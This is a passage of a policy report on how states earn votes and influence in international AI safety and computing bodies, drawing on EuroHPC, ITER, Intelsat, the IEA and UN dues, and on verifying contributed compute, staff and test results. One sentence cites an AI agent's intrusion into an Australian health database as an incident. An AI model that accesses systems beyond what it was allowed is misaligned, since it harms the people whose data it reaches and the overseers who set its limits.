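EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and European governments buy supercomputers, ties votes to payment more tightly, but only for some decisions. The statutes the EU adopted for EuroHPC give the European Commission half of all votes, which it casts as a block on the EU's behalf. The participating states divide the other half in different ways depending on the decision.

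| Decision | How the states share their half of the votes | Support a decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative budget, director, new members | Equally | The EU and half of the states' votes |
| Where to put a supercomputer | Only EU member states vote | The EU and 55 percent of member states with 65 percent of their population |
| Which bid to accept for a machine, or whether to sell it | By contribution to that machine | 75 percent of all votes |
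| Research programme | Equally at first, then only EU member states | The EU and 55 percent of the states' votes, then the same majority as for sites |

Norway and Iceland belong to EuroHPC but not to the EU. They can vote on the bids for a machine they help pay for, but not on where it will be located.

In the third row, the EU has 50 percent of the votes and needs another 25 percent, which is half of the states' votes. If the country that hosts a machine pays at least half of what the states contribute to it, the host and the EU can decide everything together, and the smaller payers' votes cannot change the result, as Luxembourg's could not in 1958. Their votes become useful when no state pays that much.

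EuroHPC counts in-kind contributions to a machine only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them in advance. A member that fails to pay what it promised loses its votes until it pays.

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* extended these rules in January 2026 to AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training and running AI models. The EU pays up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, one or more states at least match that, and private partners pay the rest. The EU and the states get computing time in proportion to what they pay. A state that paid for 1 percent of a centre with 100,000 chips would get the equivalent of 1,000 chips running all year. The states that fund a centre also vote in proportion to their contributions on matters of public oversight, such as access for companies from outside Europe.

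Governments can also lend EuroHPC computing time on their own machines, mainly for use by start-ups and small companies. Under the regulation, such loans do not count as contributions, so they earn no votes. Before signing, a state that lends computing power to an international testing body should settle whether the loan will earn votes.

### When one member pays most

No member of the ITER fusion reactor project pays a small share. Europe covers almost half of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States split the rest equally, according to Law Insider's *The ITER Project Clause Samples*. Kazakhstan's nuclear centre takes part through a technical agreement and has no vote.

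Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), members try for consensus and otherwise cast votes that "reflect their contributions". Some decisions require unanimity, including changes to the vote weighting, so a member that contributes a tenth can veto a change in the voting rule. The host must also agree to any decision on matters such as public health and safety. A smaller state that offers a site for testing dangerous AI models could reasonably ask for the same power.

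Most contributions to ITER are components. The members agreed in advance how much credit each component would earn, whatever it cost to make. This protects the other members from paying for one member's inefficiency, but it also lets a good negotiator get a lot of credit for a part that is cheap to produce at home.

Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, relied much more heavily on a single payer. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains that each member's votes were based on its estimated use of the system. The United States began in 1964 with about 60 percent of the votes, and the agreement ensured that its share could not fall below 50.5 percent as new countries joined.

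The United States held a majority of Intelsat's votes, so under a simple majority rule no other member's vote would have mattered. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent beyond the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so the United States had to win over at least one European government. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia could then provide the extra votes if all three agreed, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it on their own, and each of the three could ask for something in return for its vote. In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously.

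The 1964 agreement was temporary, and in return for its favourable terms the United States promised to negotiate a permanent one. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973, capping the American share of votes at 40 percent and creating an assembly in which each country had one vote. Five or more members from the same region could share a seat on the board that managed the system, however little they had invested.

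### Proposals for AI

Several groups have proposed international projects to build advanced AI, and most of these projects would need a rule tying voice to contributions. The most specific proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that borrows heavily from Intelsat. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

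Nine founding countries would invest in a joint project and stop training frontier models outside it. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares. Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that refrain from training frontier models on their own, with half divided equally and half by population. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no votes.

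Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

How much the two-thirds vote protects the other founders depends on which shares count. The draft treaty at the end of the note lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the shares for non-members probably carry profits but no votes. If nobody had bought the remaining 23 percent yet, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 voting shares, or 78 percent, enough to pass the two-thirds vote alone. If all 100 shares counted, the United States would need almost all of the other eight founders' shares to reach two-thirds. The requirement that six of the nine founders agree is a safer protection, but the draft treaty leaves it out. A government negotiating a plan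 like this should insist on including it.

A founder's share would also be expensive. The note forecasts that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent equally, New Zealand would owe nearly $19 billion, about 7 percent of its yearly output. Forethought concedes that the group of founders is unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks this may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

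Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that middle-sized economies could build frontier models without the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, by pooling their computing power, researchers and data. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than those two. The summary of their plan names Airbus and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as precedents but does not include a voting rule.

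*Capability club* (2026), from the European think tank ECFR, proposes that the EU open its gigafactories to partners such as Canada and Britain, which would pay something towards them and share their own computing centres in return. It suggests that joint research among these countries could be a basis for a "CERN for AI", an old idea that many people have proposed in different forms. It also advises them to leave regulation for later, because most middle powers are more interested in innovation.

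CERN is a poor model for tying votes to payments, because its members pay according to national income but each has one vote on its council. Germany, for example, pays many times what Slovakia does and has the same vote. Supporters of a CERN for AI usually mean the shared laboratory and say little about the voting.

A state could also buy influence as a shareholder. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues for letting investors from many countries own shares in the companies that develop AGI, within rules set by governments. But the influence that shares bring can be limited. Norway's oil fund owns a percent or two of most large listed companies, including Google's parent, Alphabet, but Alphabet's two founders hold special shares that give them about half of the votes.

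None of these proposals ties votes to safety contributions. Under Forethought's plan, countries must show restraint to receive benefits, but their votes depend on investment. Its draft treaty lets members contribute services instead of money, but doesn't specify how many shares a year of good testing would earn.

### An example with six members

In a hypothetical example, six governments set up a body to test AI models and contribute 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4 units, 100 in all. The table gives each member's Banzhaf index, its share of all the cases in which one member's vote decides the result. Under the first rule, each member's votes equal its contribution. Under the second, half of the votes follow contributions and the six members share the other half equally. Under the third, a decision needs the support of at least four members who together contribute more than half of the total. The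 fourth caps the largest member at 30 votes and divides its other 10 equally among the rest. Under the first, second and fourth rules, a decision needs more than half of the votes.

| Contribution | Votes equal contributions | Half the votes shared equally | Four members and over half of contributions | Largest member capped at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48% | 31.7% | 24.1% | 30.4% |
| 25 | 16% | 15% | 16.7% | 26.8% |
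| 15 | 16% | 15% | 16.7% | 19.6% |
| 10 | 12% | 15% | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| 6 | 4% | 11.7% | 13% | 8.9% |
| 4 | 4% | 11.7% | 13% | 5.4% |

Under the first rule, the member that pays 25 has no more power than the member that pays 15, because however the other four members vote, 25 votes never pass a decision that 15 would not. Under the second and third rules, the member that pays 10 has as much power as either of them.

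The member that pays 25 would still lose power if it cut its payment to 15. The total would fall to 90, and a decision would need more than 45. That member's index would fall from 16 to 9 percent, while the largest member's would rise from 48 to 64 percent. The smallest member's index would drop to zero, even though its own payment had not changed. In a body this small, each payment affects every member's power, often in ways that are hard to guess without calculating.

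### Caps, floors and the value of work

In the example, most of the benefit of a cap on the largest payer goes to the second-largest payer. The member that pays 25 gains almost eleven points, the member that pays 4 gains less than a point and a half, and the member that pays 10 loses three. So Japan or Germany would have more reason to campaign for such a cap than Estonia.

A floor helps the smallest members more directly if it is large enough. One the size of the IMF's, which shares 5.502 percent of the votes equally, would raise the two smallest members from 4 to 5.8 percent each. Sharing half of the votes equally would give them 11.7 percent each. Existing floors tend to be closer in size to the IMF's. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, for example, shares 12 percent of its votes equally.

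A guaranteed minimum of votes for poor states also has to hold when they miss payments. If a defaulter loses all its votes, as at EuroHPC, a country that misses a year's contribution because of a hurricane loses its minimum too. A rule could instead suspend only the votes that a state earns by contributing.

In-kind contributions are harder to handle because someone has to put a value on them. Suppose the smallest contribution, the 4, is a team that tests models in Kiswahili, and the other members would have to spend 20 to replace it. If the body credits the team at what it costs, the government that provides it has 4 percent of the power under the first rule. If the body credits it at replacement cost, total contributions rise to 116 and that government has 19 percent, the same as the member that pays 25 in cash.

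Crediting members for what their work costs them favours countries with expensive staff, since the same work earns more votes if Swiss testers do it. Crediting what it would cost to replace the work rewards scarce skills, but members would argue about the figure every year, and it would fall as others learned to do the work. ITER's fixed credits avoid the yearly argument, but they would suit a ten-year construction project better than AI testing, where a useful test may be obsolete in a year. Someone independent would also have to confirm that the work had been delivered before it earned any votes.

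### Different rules for different decisions

Paying for a testing programme gives a government a fair claim to help decide how to spend the money, but doesn't make its view of what counts as a dangerous model more likely to be right. At the Global Environment Facility (GEF), contributions count in the Council, but the Council must follow policies and priorities set by the conferences of the parties to treaties such as the climate convention, each in its own field. Those conferences also decide which countries are eligible for funds.

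An AI testing body could do something similar.

- Two-thirds of the members, with one vote each, would approve testing methods and safety thresholds.
- A double majority would settle the common budget.
- Members that pay for an extra project would run it themselves, as in ESA's optional programmes.
- Any change to the voting rules would need everyone's agreement, as at ITER.

The first item is the most valuable to a smaller state, and large payers will probably resist it hardest. They could also partly get around it through the budget. If the budget pays only for tests in English, an approved method for testing in Hausa will go unused. A small state could ask that a fixed share of the budget, say a fifth, go to work that the members choose with equal votes.

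### The argument over paying for voice

Supporters of contribution-based votes expect them to bring in more resources. A finance minister can defend a payment more easily if it buys a say over the whole budget, and donors that get no extra votes may earmark their money instead, as they did at the UN.

The evidence that votes themselves attract money is weak, though. ESA's members pledged a record of about €22 billion in November 2025, although each has one vote on the Council, and contracts for their companies explain this better. The six-member example also suggests that votes are a weak incentive. Rules that protect small members make the middle payments useless for gaining power, so governments have reason to pay extra only if they want something besides votes, such as computing time or test results.

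Supporters also think it is fair for those who pay to decide. But a million dollars is a far larger share of Malawi's budget than of Germany's. A body could count contributions as a share of national income, so that poor countries could afford votes. Large contributors would then get far fewer votes per dollar, and some would spend their money elsewhere.

Opponents object that tying voice to contributions lets states buy influence. Rules on dangerous AI affect people in every country, including those whose governments can't pay. No democracy today would weight its citizens' votes by the tax they pay, as Prussia did in elections to its lower house until 1918. This is a strong objection to selling votes, but the comparison with national elections is imperfect because giving each state one vote also weights citizens unequally. In the UN General Assembly, a citizen of Nauru has about 100,000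 times the weight of a citizen of India.

One option is to give votes only for safety work, so that governments have to do something useful to earn them. This would help Singapore, but it would help Kenya less because the richest states employ most of the testers. It could help the United States a great deal, because its companies hold most of the data on incidents with frontier models. If it chose to share that data, the United States could earn more votes than any other state and would then have the largest say over tests of its own companies. The rule could exclude contributions from a state's developers, or stop a state from voting on tests of its own companies' models. EuroHPC handles a similar conflict of interest by letting its private members attend board meetings but not vote.

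The loss of legitimacy is harder to fix. If the testing body is small and only its members follow its rules, outsiders have little to complain about. Once regulators elsewhere start to require its tests, governments without a vote will reasonably ask why they should accept them, and China would probably make the same argument on their behalf. Equal votes on methods and thresholds would partly answer this objection if poor states could join without paying.

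Large payers may dominate under any weighted rule, and they may leave if the rule prevents this. If the member that pays 40 left the six-member body, the body would lose 40 percent of its resources. If votes equaled contributions, the member that pays 25 would then have half of the power, and the member that pays 4 would have none. Small members may therefore be better off giving a large payer a moderate advantage than driving it away. The Trump administration would be more likely to join a body where it has extra votes than one where it has the same vote as Andorra.

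Intelsat began with a temporary deal that favoured the United States, with a promise of better terms for the other members later. Forethought suggests that this might work for AGI too. It worked for the Europeans partly because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. If the American lead in AI grows, smaller states will have less leverage at the second negotiation than at the first. A government that accepts such a deal should have the later terms, such as a cap on the largest share, written into the first agreement with a date for them to take effect.

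## Verifying that promised safety resources arrive

When votes depend on contributions, governments have a reason to exaggerate what they give. They may be tempted to exaggerate even when votes aren't at stake, because a minister who promises computing time at a summit is praised that day, whether or not anyone ever uses it. Smaller states have a particular interest in good records because they need to prove that their own contributions were real, and few of them could find out alone whether a much larger member had kept its promises.

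Most research on verifying AI agreements deals with the harder problem of how a state can show that it isn't breaking a limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into checking the computing a state declares and checking that it has no undeclared computing, such as a hidden data centre. A body that receives contributions doesn't have to search for hidden data centres, because a state that has given something wants the others to know. The body can ask the state for evidence and refuse to count any contribution without it.

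| Resource | Record of delivery | Who can check | How a state can inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Bank receipt | Treasurer, outside auditors | Presenting old spending as new |
| Seconded staff | Contract, dates, work log | The manager they report to | Sending people who keep doing their old jobs |
| Computing time | Job logs, power readings | The researchers who use it | Claiming hours on idle or outdated machines |
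| Test results | Questions, code, model version, raw answers | Another institute that repeats a sample | Running many easy tests |
| Model access | Log of versions, dates and permissions | The testers | Offering an older model, or access too late to matter |
| Incident data | Dated reports with technical detail | Others affected by the same incident | Reporting trivial incidents and omitting serious ones |

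### Money and its labels

Cash is the easiest contribution to verify. The UN reported that 55 states had paid their 2026 regular dues in full within the 30 days allowed, and it publishes what the others owe. Three national audit offices check its accounts, and those of Tanzania and Chile have both served in this role. A smaller state with a well-regarded audit office could offer the same service to an AI body.

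Even so, for 80 years the UN gave members credit for money it had never received. If members owed $100 million but paid only $80 million, the UN could spend only $80 million. The old rule counted the missing $20 million as unspent and required the UN to take it off later bills (UN News, 2026). The General Assembly changed this in mid-2026 for a four-year trial, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026). Members now get back only money that the UN received and did not use.

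It is harder to decide what a payment was for. In 2009 rich countries set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. The OECD, which has tracked progress since 2015 at the donors' request, found that they first met the goal in 2022, with nearly $116 billion. Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025), written with CARE, estimates the real value of that year's money at $28 billion to $35 billion.

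If a project is only partly about climate, Oxfam counts only part of the money. It also counts a loan by what the lender gives away, not by its face value. For example, a government that lends $100 million for a year at 2 percent interest gets back $102 million. If the market rate is 5 percent, that repayment is worth about $97.1 million today, so the lender has given away about $2.9 million, but the official total can include all $100 million.

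The gap persisted in 2024, when governments reported nearly $137 billion in climate finance, while Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion* estimates its true value at $33 billion to $45 billion. Support for low-income countries fell from $11.1 billion in 2022 to $9.6 billion in 2024 even as the reported total rose, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

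Oxfam does not dispute the OECD's arithmetic. The promise was to mobilise money, which can include loans, and a loan at market rates may still help a country that nobody else will lend to. Oxfam also campaigns for more grants, and its estimate depends on judgements about how relevant each project is to the climate. But Oxfam's method is better for measuring how much donors gave up.

The two sides can keep disagreeing because climate finance still has no universal definition (Climate Funds Update, 2026). Each government uses its own when it reports, according to the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC, 2024). Development Initiatives found that developed countries had argued that a common definition was unnecessary. Britain reclassified £1.7 billion of humanitarian and development work as climate finance. Checking is also slow. The OECD expects no data for 2025 before 2027, and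 by then an AI test from 2025 would be of little use.

A government could easily relabel a large part of its existing AI budget as safety research without lying, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves safety and also makes the model easier to sell. Asking whether the money was already in the budget before the pledge, and whether other members will get the results, would catch much of this relabeling.

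### Computing time

Contributions of computing power are usually measured in accelerator-hours, each of which is one AI chip working for one hour. A state could offer 500 chips for the last week of December, when few researchers are at work, and claim 84,000 hours. To avoid crediting hours that researchers are unlikely to use, a body should count only those it has booked. In fairness to the contributor, booked hours should count even if the body sends the machines no work. A five-year-old chip also does much less computation in an hour than a new one, so the body needs a reference chip and a rate for converting hours on other chips.

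If the body's own researchers use the promised computers, they know whether their jobs ran. It is harder to check a state that does the work itself and reports a total. Recent research offers several verification tools, each of which checks something different.

Timing can show that the chips exist and are roughly where the state says they are. A trusted server nearby sends a chip a request and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as not invasive, and asking an owner at short notice to send back a chip as relatively invasive. It proposes both for enforcing American export rules, and suggests that these could serve as a trial for wider agreements.

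Electricity use can show whether the chips were busy, since an idle chip draws a small fraction of its full power. But power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published study of how often such readings raise false alarms. The paper also describes software that sorts jobs by type using cloud companies' records, but nobody has tested this systematically against operators who try to deceive it.

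An auditor can check the work by repeating part of it on other machines and comparing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this check and notes that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. Under a limit on training, that difference could hide extra computing. A state in a contribution scheme could instead add pointless repetition to claim 50% more hours. The body should therefore credit the hours a job would need on the reference chip if run efficiently.

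None of these tools reveals why a state ran a job. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses software that distinguishes large-scale training from the ordinary use of a finished model, and warns that operators might disguise one as the other. Even if the software worked perfectly, a training run for a commercial product could look the same as one for a safety study. To tell them apart, the body would have to judge the results, which is another reason to count only work whose results the other members receive.

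Many of the tools that Baker and colleagues describe do not exist yet, and they are meant for thousands of chips running for months. Smaller contributions need less verification. A pledge of 1.2 million accelerator-hours equals about 137 chips running all year, and job logs, a site visit and a rerun of a sample of the jobs are probably enough to verify it.

Secrecy is the most likely objection to verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways of verifying AI agreements, covers only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that could easily decide whether a government lets an inspector in. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

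A contributor can avoid most of this by setting aside machines solely for the body's work. An inspector can then see everything on them without learning about the state's other projects. If the machines have to be shared, the state could record a fingerprint of the data that enters and leaves them, a short code that would no longer match if someone later altered the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the case where neither side trusts the other's chips to do the recording.

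### Staff, tests, models and incidents

The manager who receives seconded staff is best placed to verify that a government has delivered the staff time it promised. A staff-year is one person's full-time work for a year, and the usual problem is a secondee who still spends two days a week working for the ministry at home. The manager can report this if the contract says whose work comes first. The body should also list the skills it needs in advance and be free to reject candidates, or it will receive whoever the ministries can most easily spare.

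A second institute can verify test results by rerunning some of the tests, but a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. In the testing network, for example, a difference in settings lowered Singapore's mathematics score. The body should ask both teams for an explanation before it withholds credit. It should also agree on the list of tests in advance and require every result, since a state might otherwise report only the results that suit it.

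Most smaller states will receive model access rather than provide it, so they will often be the ones checking it. Their testers should record which version they saw, whether its safeguards were on, how many questions they could ask and how long they had, since two months of access before release is much more useful than three days. A developer could also show testers one version and release another, so the body should keep a fingerprint of the tested model's file to compare with the released one. It's unclear whether a government should get credit for access that a company gives voluntarily. The credit makes more sense if the government required the access or paid for it.

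Missing incident reports are hard to detect. A state that reports two incidents may have had only two, or may have hidden twenty. Incidents that cross borders offer a partial check. For example, the OpenAI agent's intrusion into the Australian health database should appear in both Australian and American reports. If only Australia reported it, the body could ask Washington about the omission. Crediting states for each report would encourage them to send trivial ones. It would be better to credit a state for requiring companies to report incidents and for passing those reports on by a deadline, and to deduct credit when a serious omission comes to light.

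### Promises to keep something ready

Some promises apply only in an emergency that may never come. A state might promise to provide 500 chips and a team of testers within two days of a serious AI incident. The body then has to check that the state could deliver them, as the International Energy Agency (IEA) has checked its members' readiness for oil emergencies for fifty years.

Western governments and Japan founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, after Arab producers had cut off oil to several of them. Under the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), the current text of its founding treaty, members had to hold reserves equal to 60 days of their net oil imports, a requirement later raised to 90 days. Under an annex, oil in refinery tanks, storage terminals and tankers in port counts, but oil in pipelines, service stations, military stores and ships at sea does not.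 Members deduct 10 percent for oil they could not get out in a crisis, such as the oil at the bottom of a tank. A country that imports 200,000 barrels a day therefore has to hold 20 million barrels to be credited with 18 million, or 90 days.

A member can count oil that it stores abroad if the host government has agreed not to block its transfer in an emergency. An AI body would need the same condition for chips in another country's data centre.

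The IEA checks compliance using the monthly oil statistics that members submit. According to bne IntelliNews' *How long would countries' oil stocks last?*, Australia had 49 days of cover in March 2026 and was the only member well below the 90-day minimum. Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026) reported that the 32 members agreed that month to release 400 million barrels because of war in the Middle East. The United States promised 172 million of them, although as a net exporter it has no minimum.

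Countries earn no votes for holding oil reserves. Each of the 29 countries in the treaty's 2018 voting table has 3 votes, and they share another 100 based on how much oil they consume. Australia and South Korea each have 4 of the 187 votes, although South Korea held 208 days of reserves in March 2026. The consumption votes are also out of date. South Korea has 1 and Germany has 7, but South Korea now uses more oil than Germany. Any change to the votes must be unanimous.

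Governments have mostly kept the reserves anyway, because the oil protects their own economies first. They also have a reason to do so under the treaty's emergency sharing scheme, which members have never activated. The scheme calculates each member's share as if it held the required reserves, so a member that held less would run short. Safety resources are different, because much of the benefit of a state's testing work goes to others. An AI body may therefore need to offer votes or some other reward for contributions, which the IEA does not need to do.

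### How the price list decides who ranks higher

Rewarding contributions requires a common unit, so non-cash contributions need a price. Suppose State A gives $10 million, 2.25 staff-years valued at $200,000 each, and 1.2 million accelerator-hours, while State B gives $13 million in cash.

| Price of an accelerator-hour | A's cash and staff | A's computing time | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
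| $2.00 | $10.45m | $2.40m | $12.85m | $13m |
| $2.125 | $10.45m | $2.55m | $13.00m | $13m |
| $3.00 | $10.45m | $3.60m | $14.05m | $13m |

A ranks below B if renting a chip is priced at $2 an hour and above B at $3, even though their contributions stay the same. They tie at $2.125. Rental prices depend on the chip, the length of the contract and how scarce chips are that month, so either $2 or $3 could be an honest figure.

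The ranking also depends on the staff rate. If the body valued a staff-year at $300,000, A would have $13.08 million at the $2 price and would pass B. If auditors accepted only 800,000 of A's hours at $3 each, A would drop back to $12.85 million, behind B.

States with supercomputers will want a high price for computing time, and states that pay cash will want a low one. Members can discuss the price more honestly before anyone has pledged, because they don't yet know whom it will help. They could set it at the average price the body would have paid over the past year to rent the same chips on the same terms. They can also make the price matter less by giving a committee seat to every state with at least $5 million in credit, since A and B both qualify at any of these prices. If only the largest contributor gets a seat, A and B will fight over small differences in the price.

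### A procedure for crediting contributions

A new body could put these pieces together in seven steps.

1. Define what counts before anyone makes a pledge. For computing, the definition would name the reference chip and say that only booked hours count. For research, it would require that members receive the results.
2. Fix the prices for two or three years and publish how the body calculated them.
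3. Deliver the resource to a named recipient, who signs for it within 30 days or says what is missing.
4. Audit a random sample, using auditors from states that have nothing to gain from the result. If a tenth of the sampled hours turn out to be false, the body deducts a tenth of the total.
5. Credit only what has passed the audit, and publish the amounts.
6. Let credit expire. If it lost a third of its original value each year, B's $13 million would count as $8.7 million after one year and as nothing after three. Test results could expire sooner, when the body retires the test.
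7. Allow an appeal within 60 days to three people from uninvolved states. The undisputed part of the credit stands in the meantime.

Even a small random sample can catch false reports. If one in six of a state's reported jobs never ran, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of the false ones more than 97 percent of the time. The auditors need a complete list of jobs and have to choose the sample themselves.

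Letting credit expire makes room for newcomers, but it can disadvantage a state that makes one large contribution, such as building a laboratory. The body could spread the credit for a building over the years its members use it.

Verification also has to be cheap enough for poor contributors. A $20,000 audit would cost a third as much as Kenya's $60,000 team of Kiswahili testers. For contributions below about half a million dollars, a signed receipt and an occasional spot check would be enough, and the common budget should pay for the check. A state could avoid audits by splitting a large contribution into small ones, so the limit should apply to its total for the year.

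### Members that cannot pay and members that will not

The best-known penalty for failing to deliver is in Article 19 of the UN Charter, under which a state that owes two years' dues loses its General Assembly vote. The Assembly may still let the state vote if it could not pay for reasons beyond its control. Four members were that far behind in June 2025, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 June 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025). By February 2026 the number was nine, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026). ISHR, a human rights group in Geneva, says that Venezuela owes nearly 16 years' worth of dues and that the Assembly has let São Tomé and Príncipe vote under the exemption.

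The exemption matters because some governments have the money but can't send it. In 2021 Iran lost its vote while American sanctions blocked its payments, and recovered it after Washington allowed South Korea to pay the dues from frozen Iranian funds. An AI body could face a similar problem if a smaller state promised a hundred advanced chips and then couldn't get an American export licence. The body should excuse the delay but not credit the state for chips that haven't arrived.

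The United States, the largest contributor, paid $725 million towards the UN's regular budget in September 2026 and still owed $1.312 billion, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*. A UN spokesman said that this payment, along with $102 million for peacekeeping, had removed the risk that the United States would lose its vote in 2027.

The amount seems to have been close to the minimum. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) puts American arrears at the end of that month at $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, a total of about $4.3 billion. At the rates it gives, two years of American dues also come to about $4.3 billion. A very small country paying the lowest rate can lose its vote for owing less than $100,000.

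Members may also be unwilling to apply the penalty to a great power. By the start of 1965 the Soviet Union and France owed enough to lose their votes, because they had refused to pay for peacekeeping missions they considered illegal. The Assembly avoided deciding the question by holding almost no votes that session. That August the United States stopped demanding the penalty.

Losing a vote bothers a large state that wants a say. The United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011, after the agency admitted Palestine, and lost its vote there in 2013. It left, then rejoined in 2023 and agreed to pay off more than $600 million in arrears. US officials said they were worried that China was filling the gap, including on AI standards. But the threat of losing a vote doesn't influence a government that is leaving, and the next administration announced another departure.

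An AI body could avoid some of these problems by basing each member's votes on its audited deliveries. A member that promised 40 units and delivered 20 would hold 20 votes, without anyone having to propose a punishment, and members would have no two-year threshold to stay just below.

That still wouldn't replace the missing resources. When the United States and China paid late, the UN cut peacekeeping and human rights work, and the members that had paid on time could do little about it. A small body should therefore sign only contracts it can cover with what it has already received, and plan its most important tests so that they can continue without the largest contributor.

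## Judging whether influence was gained

An audited receipt shows what a state gave to a body, but not whether the gift changed the members' decisions, and nobody can observe what they would have decided without it. The American political scientist Robert Dahl used the same comparison in 1957 when he defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Researchers have four main ways to estimate what would have happened without the contribution. They compare what the state wanted with what it got, follow the drafts and meetings that led to the decision, ask the people who took part, or compare the state with similar ones that did not contribute.

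### Comparing wishes with outcomes

Political scientists call this method preference attainment. Researchers used it to score EU governments from 0 to 100, and it works whenever a state's aim and the final text can be placed on the same scale.

Suppose six members of a testing body negotiate over what share of its tests should be in languages other than English. The first draft sets the share at 20 percent, Kenya asks for 60, and the members agree on 40. The other five members wanted 10, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent, so without Kenya they would probably have settled near their median of 40 or their average of 38. Kenya therefore probably added 2 points or nothing, although its minister could truthfully say that the share had doubled and that Kenya got half of the increase it wanted.

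In *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980), the British philosopher Brian Barry distinguished luck, the chance that someone gets what they want without acting, from the difference that acting makes. If votes are random, a member's vote decides the outcome in the eleven-member body with one vote each 24.6 percent of the time. In the other 75.4 percent of cases, the other ten members have already settled the result, and the member likes that result half the time, which adds 37.7 percent. The member therefore gets its way 62.3 percent of the time, but its vote matters in only about two-fifths of those successes. On the same assumption, Luxembourg would have got its way half the time under the 12-vote rule of 1958, although its vote could never decide the outcome.

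The method also depends on knowing what a state wanted. A delegation that asks for 90 in order to get 60 seems to have failed, and one that asks only for what it expects to get seems to have succeeded. A ministry can avoid this problem with little effort by writing down, before the talks start, what it wants, what it expects to happen if it stays silent, and which other members want the same thing. Officials who write this afterwards are likely to remember the prospects as worse than they were.

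### Following drafts and meetings

Process tracing means working out, in order, who proposed what, who met whom and when the text changed. The published drafts on the UN's scientific panel show roughly when the limit on members per nationality was added, removed and restored, but not which delegation got it restored. To find that out, a researcher would need the delegations' written proposals or a diplomat willing to talk.

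In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by how much it can prove. Some evidence must exist if a claim is true. If Norway got a paragraph changed, for example, it must have raised the matter before the change, so the claim fails if a draft already had the new wording before Norway's first contact. Van Evera called this a hoop test, because the claim has to jump through it. Other evidence would hardly exist unless the claim were true, such as an email from the chair's office saying that a new sentence was added to satisfy Norway. He called this a smoking gun. Finding such an email nearly proves the claim, but not finding one proves little, since few chairs write them.

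Tracing takes weeks and misses influence that leaves no record. A drafter may leave out a clause knowing that Panama would object, and no archive will show that Panama had any effect. Anyone with forty documents can also arrange some of them to suggest that their own government brought about the outcome. It helps to write down rival explanations first and look just as hard for evidence of those.

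### Asking participants

Participants know about conversations that no document records, so researchers also ask them who was influential. Daniel Naurin and Rutger Lindahl asked officials in the EU Council's working groups whom they cooperated with most. In their 2010 study, Sweden and Denmark ranked high, although both had stayed out of the euro. A high rank means that colleagues find a delegation useful to work with, which probably helps the delegation but doesn't necessarily mean that it changes any texts.

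People are less reliable when they assess themselves. In *Ministeri Ranne tekoälyn turvallisuutta edistävässä YK:n huippukokouksessa* (Perussuomalaisten eduskuntaryhmä, 2026), a press release from the Finns Party's members of parliament, the party's own minister, Lulu Ranne, says that several conversations at the Barbados summit showed that others trust "small Finland" on AI. Those conversations are weak evidence, because delegates seldom tell a visiting minister that they distrust her country.

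Campaigners claim influence too. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write that a proposal for an international panel on AI from their own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, "informed" the UN advisory body's 2024 recommendations. The proposal may have helped, but Canada and France had announced a plan for an International Panel on AI in 2018, so the advisory body could have got the idea from several places.

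The best witness to a state's influence is usually a delegate who lost to it. If an American negotiator says that the United States lost a paragraph because of Finland, the negotiator is unlikely to be flattering Finland.

### Comparing states that paid with states that didn't

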